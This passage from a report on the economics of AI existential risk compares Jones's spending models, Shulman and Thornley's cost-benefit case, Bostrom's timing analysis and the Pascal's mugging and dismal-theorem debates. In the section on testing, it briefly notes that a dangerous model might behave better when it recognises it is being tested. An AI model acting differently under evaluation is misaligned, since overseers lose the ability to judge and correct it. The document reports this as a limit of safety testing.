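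Later versions report the same results. The abstract of Jones's published chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* keeps every main figure from the working paper but gives the period of risk as the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. Jones's slides from August 2025 show identical simulation results. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, also gives an average slightly above 8 per cent, with no spending in about a third of runs.

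### When the best amount is zero

Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar is, because later dollars buy less. The first dollar costs u′(*y*) in lost satisfaction and brings αφδ₀β*V* in extra survival. Dividing both by u′(*y*) and replacing α with ξ*T* gives the condition for spending nothing:

ξ*T* × WTP < 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

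In practice, someone who opposes all spending has to argue that the danger is tiny or that little can be done about it, and these claims require different evidence. If nobody knows how to reduce a large risk, spending on reducing it directly isn't justified, though spending on research into how to reduce it may be.

More effective tools can justify a smaller budget, because the same reduction in risk costs less. When Jones raises the effectiveness parameter ξ from 0.5 to 0.8, the best share to spend falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent.

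### The missing cost

The baseline answer fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years of consumption. People would be paying roughly four times what the reduction is worth to them.

The model counts the safety bought by ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted all ten years of lost consumption, the first dollar would buy 42 cents' worth of safety instead of $4.20, and the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero. *T* would drop out of the condition for spending nothing, which would become ξ × WTP < 1.

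For a ten-year period, this correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's answers therefore still hold if the risks are ten times as large as stated, so the amount to spend would be 8.3 per cent of GDP a year for a 5 per cent risk and 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts such estimates and thinks the danger falls within the decade can still defend a very large budget. The case is much weaker with risks of 0 to 2 per cent. By a rough estimate, the best amount to spend would be zero in more than 80 per cent of the main runs and in about half of the runs with risks up to 10 per cent.

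Totals are safer to work with. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs a tenth of a year's GDP, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.1/120, or about 0.08 percentage points. Jones's baseline assumptions imply a reduction of only 0.03 points. In the slides, Jones calls $100 billion, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, straightforward to justify. Spent once, that sum would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 36,000 to break even. The baseline curve implies less than half that reduction, but it may well understate what small budgets can achieve, because its starting slope comes from a guess about the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. A sensible programme would start with the cheapest and most promising projects.

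### The case without distant generations

Shulman and Thornley count the whole cost and reach a more modest conclusion. They consider AI catastrophes, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that would kill at least five billion people. They calculate from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade.

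They then list measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion in total over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, this would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 per cent a year, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, reduces that to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations are given no weight.

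These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1, but both figures are judgements. The lower figure means the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the measures would fail the test. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because Shulman and Thornley can also justify them by the observed frequency of pandemics as damaging as COVID-19, while there is no comparable record for AI.

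The two analyses also support very different AI budgets. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or $1 billion a year. Jones's one per cent of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, by Gilson's figure. Shulman and Thornley expect much more from each dollar. On Jones's baseline curve, spending $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of what they assume for their measures. Shulman and Thornley say that less than $100 million a year goes to reducing catastrophic AI risk. Both analyses support spending much more, but they offer little guidance on whether to spend ten times as much or 3,000 times as much.

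### Why democratic policy might stop there

Longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on this argument because it could justify excessive measures, such as paying researchers to abandon any slightly risky technology, building sealed underground colonies, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund both. Voters would remove a government that tried this, and Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing such burdens on people who reject them.

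They argue that little would be lost by spending only what cost-benefit analysis justifies, because the best measures for protecting the distant future also save lives now. Safety measures also overlap, so each one removes less risk once others are in place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen begins to spread and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point.

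Refuges, where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, are an exception. They would save few of the people alive today, so they do badly in an ordinary analysis. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people, which at $5 a year per American comes to $1.65 billion a year. They think longtermists could try to persuade citizens to offer more, but should not lobby, even in private, for spending more than citizens are willing to pay.

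This is a good argument about legitimacy, since a government that overrides its voters on such a question is unlikely to keep the policy for long. The claim that little would be lost is less certain, because it depends on cheap measures removing most of the risk. AI risk might have no cheap solution. In that case, spending only what the benefits to present citizens justify could leave much of the danger in place, and longtermists would be giving up a great deal.

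### Whether money can buy the safety

Jones's ξ is not based on data. The simulations draw it from a range of 0 to 0.99, which assumes that spending never increases the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) doubts this assumption, because many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. For example, research that makes AI easier to control might also make it more profitable and speed up its release. A funder should therefore ask how much risk each project might remove and how it could make things worse.

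Large budgets also take time to spend well. If spending on AI safety were already $1 billion a year and doubled every year, it would still take more than eight years to reach $310 billion, which is most of Jones's decade. If the money arrived sooner, funders would spend much of it competing for the same specialists.

Slowing AI development could cost a large share of GDP almost immediately because, as in the pandemic, the cost would be lost output. That cost includes delayed benefits from AI, but Jones's spending model takes the growth of AI as given. Lashkari, the paper's discussant at a conference, objected to this assumption in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat spending on safety separately from AI development.

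Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also asked about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as an extreme concentration of economic and political power. The value of a statistical life cannot measure that loss, so the analysis may understate the case for some precautions.

Lashkari also objects that Jones's model has a single decision, whereas information about the danger arrives over time. This weakens the case for fixing a ten-year budget now. A government can fund several kinds of work for two years, drop what fails and expand what succeeds. Such a programme would cost far less than 1 per cent of GDP and would provide some evidence about ξ.

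### Who pays

Chevalier questions whether countries will pay at all, using asteroid defence as a test. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on it, roughly halving the risk from an impact that would destroy all or much of the country. Over ten years this lowers each American's risk of death by about 1.2 in 100,000, saving about 4,000 lives on average in a population of 340 million. The government has therefore spent about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's baseline.

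Public indifference does not explain the low spending on asteroid defence. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not work on it. Spending may be low because people find tiny risks hard to judge, or because they value preventing extinction at less than the sum of all the individual lives. Past spending does not show that a low budget is right, but it suggests that a budget on Jones's scale would need far more political support than asteroid defence has ever had.

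This is harder because the risk is global. Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country would not pay for it alone. If several countries shared the cost, each could gain more than it spent, but each would still prefer the others to pay. Chevalier sees a worse problem if the United States restrains its own AI developers, because other countries might respond by taking more risks to gain an advantage. A government should therefore check which measures are worth their full cost to its own citizens and start with those, while it negotiates with other countries over the rest.

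Companies face a similar problem. Jones describes the race between AI laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each sees little to gain from slowing down alone. One of Jones's suggestions is to tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would put some of the cost on the firms that create the risk, but it would also make AI more expensive to develop. The case for it therefore depends partly on how much people would lose if the benefits of AI came later.

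## Weighing the benefits of earlier AI against the danger

Slowing AI down may prevent a catastrophe, but it also postpones AI's benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, and if advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to deaths that could have been avoided. Economic models of this choice suggest that people now alive could gain, on average, from accepting large risks if AI greatly lengthened their lives. The case for haste is much weaker if future generations also count, and it depends on whether developers would pause before deploying the most dangerous systems.

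### Trading growth for risk

Jones's spending model took the growth of AI as given. In the earlier paper *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) treats it as a choice and asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The planner in this model spends nothing on safety and chooses only how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

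In the 2023 working-paper version, the planner picks the number of years, *T*, that maximises

e^(−δ*T*) × u(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

The first part is the chance of surviving *T* years at a yearly extinction risk of δ. The second is people's satisfaction, u, once growth at rate *g* has raised consumption from today's level, *c*₀. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors keep their new standard of living forever.

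As people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of a year's consumption. The planner should switch the AI off when that multiple reaches *g*/δ, the growth rate the AI brings divided by its annual risk. The multiple is now about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If the AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk each year, *g*/δ is 10, so the planner runs it until the multiple rises from 6 to 10.

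How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, without limit. When γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, so if it is 6 today on some scale, even infinite wealth could raise it only to 7.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
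|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/δ is only 5. The multiple is already above that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones made up both risk figures, so neither 40 years nor zero is a recommendation. But the results show that two people who agree about the growth and the danger can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich.

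The model also exaggerates what society gives up by stopping AI, because it assumes no growth without it. Houlden (2024), in an extension also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. In the case where this matters most, the best length of time to run AI before stopping falls from 37 years to 15.

### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when society permanently adopts the AI. In one scenario, growth rises from 2 to 10 per cent a year. In the other, an extreme case that economists call a singularity, consumption immediately becomes infinite. The AI may also cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

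| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, making everyone infinitely rich hardly raises the tolerable risk, but halving the death rate raises it about sixfold. Wealth has sharply diminishing returns, whereas Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both affect who is alive. The planner discounts future well-being at 1 per cent a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent therefore cuts the total discount rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes a steady stream of well-being worth a third more. That gain alone would justify a risk of up to 25 per cent, because a 75 per cent chance of receiving four thirds of the original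 value is worth the same as the original value.

The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on the claim that AI will extend lives. Forecasts of rapid growth do not support that claim, so a planner should ask for separate evidence for it.

### The 97 per cent threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) centres his argument on longer life. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette and instead compares it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die of the disease without treatment.

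Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later. He does not define AGI or superintelligence precisely, and he treats the launch as a single event, although it would probably be gradual.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine might hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

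(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, not an acceptable level of risk. A launch with a 97 per cent risk gives people an average of 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they would have without it, but that average combines a small chance of a very long life with a near certainty that everyone dies immediately. Bostrom has since said that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. The calculation also compares only launching now and never launching, and waiting may be better than either.

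### When to stop waiting

Suppose safety research reduces the risk by the same fraction every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In Bostrom's model these effects balance when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The death rate is *m*₀ (1/40 a year) before the launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400 a year) after a successful one. The risk falls at rate *r*. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The planner launches as soon as the risk is at or below *p*\*.

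If research does not reduce the risk, *p*\* is still 97 per cent. It is about 69 per cent if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, 19 per cent if it falls by 10 per cent a year, and 3 per cent if it halves every year.

If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. Waiting that long would give people about 910 more years of life on average, compared with 700 if the launch happened at once, even though about a fifth of those now alive would die before it. A risk well below 97 per cent can therefore still be far too high to accept today.

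The optimal wait is short when safety improves quickly, because the risk is soon low, and also when safety barely improves, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but real. For a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives about 31 years (the paper prints 14.3, apparently by mistake).

In the model, slow progress in safety research can be a reason to launch AI sooner. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, a planner whose only aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive should launch immediately. Many people would see this result as a reason to reject that aim.

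A planner who repeats the calculation every year gets closer to launching as long as safety keeps improving, because the rule sets a target for the risk rather than a fixed number of years. This answers one reader's worry that the planner would always find the same delay ahead and never launch.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about how people value the extra years. The table shows the best waiting time when the initial risk is 50 per cent. Each row after the first keeps the changes from the rows above.

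| What people value | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after the launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years worth less in a long life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

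The discount here means that people care less about a year simply because it is further away. This discounting makes the planner more cautious, because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead while the chance of dying at the launch is immediate.

The planner is less cautious if life will be better after the launch, and a higher discount rate can then shorten the wait instead of lengthening it. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and life after the launch is no better than now, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

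The quality of life after the launch has only a limited effect on when to launch. Even if that life were infinitely good, a planner with a 3 per cent discount rate would wait until the risk fell to about 34 per cent, which would take about three and a half years if it started at 50 per cent. People who die before the launch and people who die because of it both miss that life, so the planner still has to weigh one risk against the other.

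The last row accounts for the fact that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom uses a curve with a γ of 0.26, a typical value in health economics. This figure applies to length of life, so it is not comparable with the values of 2 and 3 in Jones's model, which apply to consumption. It also comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, so applying it to 1,400 years is a large extrapolation. With this curve and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the planner launches when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21 per cent.

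### Moving quickly, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady pace. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to produce a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

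In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the following five years and 2 per cent after that. An initial risk of 50 per cent falls to about 39 per cent when AGI arrives and 20 per cent by the end of the first two periods after its arrival. The best pause is 1.3 years, the combined length of those two periods. Waiting five more years would lower the risk only to about 16 per cent.

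If the planner could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in this scenario would be to develop it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26 per cent instead of 20, but the launch would come five years sooner.

The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress, and the rates are assumed rather than measured. In the model, the burst also begins as soon as AGI exists, however little preparation came before. If researchers need those five years to develop tests and train staff, AGI arriving early could make the pause much less productive.

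### Letting tests set the date

A planner who is unsure how dangerous a system is can use tests to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's model, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, an average of 50. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. Ignoring the reduction in risk between tests, one pass would lower the average estimate to about 20 per cent, and one failure would raise it to about 80.

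The planner therefore needs a policy that responds to evidence instead of a fixed launch date. In the scenario with AGI five years away, the average pause under the best policy is 1.1 years if the initial risk was 1 per cent and 5.5 years if it was 99 per cent. Compared with the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because passing results make an earlier launch worthwhile.

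Bostrom notes that these tests can identify a terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They can also mislead if a dangerous system behaves better because it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often. A test is useful only if the people in charge would delay a launch after a failure.

### Consent and conflicting interests

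In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and Bostrom has none showing that people would accept his trade.

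Even a majority vote would leave a serious conflict between old and young. In the earlier case, with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

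A person who thinks 70 years make a full life would disagree, and would give more weight to people younger than that. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth prolonging today because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

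People also care about their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this argument covers only people alive today, many of whom also care about future generations.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to represent the expected share of humanity that dies. By that measure, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find the second plan monstrous, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom has replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the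 lottery would produce very unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on values that the life-expectancy calculation leaves out.

Häggström's broader complaint is that Bostrom can present a dramatic argument for speed and then, when challenged, say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom has answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics but considers it worth studying as one part of a more complete position. He also points out that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. Critics accept this but reply that valuing future people less is very different from not caring whether any exist. They are right, and a government that used the model for policy would have to add the value of future people existing.

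### When future generations count

Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, took the impersonal view and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years and every year were equally valuable, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, enough to justify a delay of up to ten million years.

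Other dangers limit how long it is safe to wait. Suppose humanity faces a yearly existential risk *h* from sources that successful AI would remove, and the risk from AI falls at a yearly rate *r*. The best time to launch for long-term survival is when the risk from AI has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). If *h* is 0.1 per cent (an invented figure) and the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about 38 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. If *h* is 1 per cent, the wait is about 17 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly concludes that delay tends to help when the risk from AI is high compared with other existential risks and to do harm when it is low.

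A planner can compromise between the two moral views. One of Bostrom's readers proposed that people now alive give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations. In the same example, this would delay the launch from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cut the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6. Even a modest concern for the future can therefore remove most of the danger, but about 39 per cent of people now alive would die before the launch, compared with 21 per cent under the original plan.

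Giving more weight to future people can favour either caution or risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the tolerable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate. This is because longer lives mean a larger population in every later generation, and Jones's planner counts each additional person as a gain.

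That result depends on how much a larger population is worth. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* compares several valuations, assuming that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The tolerable risk is 52 per cent if welfare rises in proportion to the number of people, but only 8 per cent if additional people count for much less. The higher figure does not suit someone who wants humanity to survive but sees no special value in making it larger.

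### Assumptions that could change the answer

The recommended speed also depends on several facts that nobody knows. The examples below again use an initial risk of 50 per cent where one is needed.

- Safety research has to reduce the risk at a useful rate. In the simplest model, the advice changes from launching now to waiting 9.4 years as the yearly reduction goes from 1 to 10 per cent, and nobody has measured this rate.
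- Success has to lengthen lives enormously. If life expectancy rose only from 40 to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent instead of 97, and the best wait with a 10 per cent yearly reduction would be almost 20 years.
- Superintelligence has to be the only quick way to defeat ageing. If other medicine cut the death rate to the same low level once AGI existed, the best pause in the five-year scenario would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. Critics object that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is. He has agreed that such advances would justify waiting longer, but considers progress so far slow.
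- Death has to be the worst outcome. If failure meant suffering as bad as 1,400 good years are good (an invented comparison), the break-even risk would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent.

Some readers doubt that the benefits would reach everyone. This matters a great deal for fairness but has little effect on a calculation based on averages. If only half the population received the longer lives, the break-even risk would still be about 94 per cent.

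### Whether the pause would happen

Developing AI quickly ("swift to harbor") is good advice only if developers then deploy it slowly ("slow to berth"). Bostrom thinks the least troublesome way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead over competitors. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any current lead is only a few months, shorter than the 1.3-year pause in his example.

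A longer pause would probably need government action or an international agreement, and Bostrom lists many ways these could go wrong. Work might move to secret projects or less cautious countries, a military exemption might encourage destructive uses, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once it ended. He therefore says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One critic calls much of the list a caricature and doubts, for instance, that a pause beginning in 2026 would come too early.

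The table uses the scenario with AGI five years away to illustrate how much depends on the pause. It applies Bostrom's rates of safety progress and his simplest measure, years of life for people now alive, and again assumes an initial risk of 50 per cent.

| Plan | Risk at launch | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|
| AGI now, no pause | 50% | 700 |
| AGI now, 1.3-year pause | 26% | 1,002 |
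| AGI in five years, no pause | 39% | 762 |
| AGI in five years, 1.3-year pause | 20% | 960 |

Hurrying AI development leads to the best result if there is a pause and the worst if there isn't. If hurrying doesn't change the chance of a pause, it is better only when that chance is above about 60 per cent.

Hurrying could also make a pause less likely, because it leaves governments less time to negotiate one. If the chance of a pause were 60 per cent after a rush and 80 per cent after five more years of preparation, people would live about 880 years on average with the rush and about 920 with the delay. A planner who favours speed for the sake of people now alive should therefore try to secure the pause before helping anyone hurry.

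## When probabilities are tiny or unreliable

So far, this report has used expected value to settle many comparisons. Expected value can mislead when a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else, when the worst outcome has no clear limit, or when the probability is little more than a guess. Planners can often still decide in these cases, because for many choices the same option is best across the whole range of probabilities that informed people defend.

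### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, in return for ten times that amount tomorrow. Pascal sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his promise, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses, because a stranger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

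The mugger then claims magical powers that can provide any number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and would keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). The expected gain is 10¹⁸/10¹⁶, or 100 days, in exchange for one, so Pascal pays. The puzzle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, arises for anyone who values every extra happy day as much as the last and always maximises expected value, even though it involves no infinite quantities.

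There is a serious argument that Pascal was right to let a tiny chance of a vast reward outweigh a certain, smaller one. Suppose someone would always give up 1 per cent of their chance of a reward to make the reward ten times as large. After about 3,700 such trades, they have exchanged a certain reward for a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of an unimaginably large one. Anyone who wants to stop along the way has to explain why a trade on the same terms was good at one step and bad at the next.

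One explanation is that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be. If the limit were a billion happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of any outcome would be worth at most a ten-millionth of a happy day. The drawback is that a person close to the limit would see almost no value in further gains, however many people those gains helped.

Pascal also made the avoidable mistake of giving the same probability to every magical promise, however extravagant, even though he had sensibly lowered his probability when the offer rose from 100 livres to 20,000. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a sequel to the story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This is sensible for planners too, because nobody can tell a chance of 1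 in 10 quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller, and that difference alone would reverse Pascal's decision.

A simpler defence is to ignore every chance below a cutoff, such as 1 in a million. This stops the mugger, but the result depends on how finely the planner divides a risk. Suppose 10,000 laboratories each have a 1 in 2 million chance a year of releasing a deadly pathogen. Each chance is below the cutoff, but the total risk is about 0.5 per cent a year. A cutoff should therefore apply to the total risk a policy addresses, and it should be very low. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists call anything below 5 per cent "extremely unlikely", and that most risks people insure against are also below 5 per cent.

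### The danger and the difference one action makes

Whether work on AI risk resembles Pascal's mugging depends on which probability is tiny. Few people now call the chance of rapid AI progress tiny. Even Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

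The chance that a single action changes the outcome may well be tiny. Suppose there is a 5 per cent risk that AI kills everyone, and 10,000 people working on the problem together cut it by a tenth. Each person's average contribution is 0.5 percentage points divided by 10,000, or 1 in 2 million. With 8 billion lives at stake, that still saves 4,000 lives in expectation. At the mugger's odds, the same calculation gives less than a millionth of one life.

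The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, which people do not usually consider a mugging even though a single vote hardly ever decides an election. But the boundary is not always clear. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a stranger for a pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic, though infinitesimal, chance that an everyday action affects humanity's fate. A planner can check for this by counting only the people alive today. The case for the 10,000 workers easily passes that test, while the man's argument almost certainly fails it.

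Governments usually choose whole programmes, which are more likely to make a difference than one person's work. No reasonable cutoff for ignoring small probabilities would exclude Shulman and Thornley's figure of 1 in 1,000 for their package, though people can doubt the figure itself.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Pascal's enormous stakes came from a stranger's imagination, but they can also arise from ordinary statistics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the distant future. If consumption is 1 today and *C* in the future, and *y* is the logarithm of *C*, the answer is

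*M* = β ∫ e^(−γ*y*) f(*y*) d*y*

Here β is a discount on the future, f(*y*) is the probability distribution of *y*, and γ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In a catastrophe *y* is far below zero, so the term e^(−γ*y*) is huge. This reflects how much one more unit of consumption is worth to people who have almost nothing.

If f is a bell curve with a known spread, very bad outcomes become rare fast enough to keep *M* finite. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate gives the curve a fat tail. As disasters get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than their harm grows, so *M* is infinite.

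Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on λ, the value per person of civilisation's survival, in multiples of a year's consumption. Under the dismal theorem, *M* still grows without limit as λ rises, however many observations people have collected, because they cannot learn enough about the extreme tail from a finite amount of experience.

A simple case shows what this means for a budget. When γ is 2, people should be willing to give up a share of their consumption equal to

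*q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

to remove a probability *q* of total catastrophe. With *q* at 0.5 per cent and λ at 1,000, the share is 83 per cent, which is Weitzman's own example. If λ is 100, roughly the usual value of one person's life, the share falls to 33 per cent, and if λ is 10,000 it rises to 98. Nobody knows the right λ for a civilisation, yet it largely determines the answer.

Weitzman also objects to cutoffs, because a small and imprecise probability is not zero. In his model, the less we know about the tail, the more it matters. He lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might be comparable with climate change. In 2009 he considered climate change by far the most worrying, though he admitted this might be little more than intuition.

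### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus accepts that extreme events can matter greatly but thinks the theorem's conditions are too special to overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. One condition, he explains in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), is that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Treating the loss as enormous but finite avoids this.

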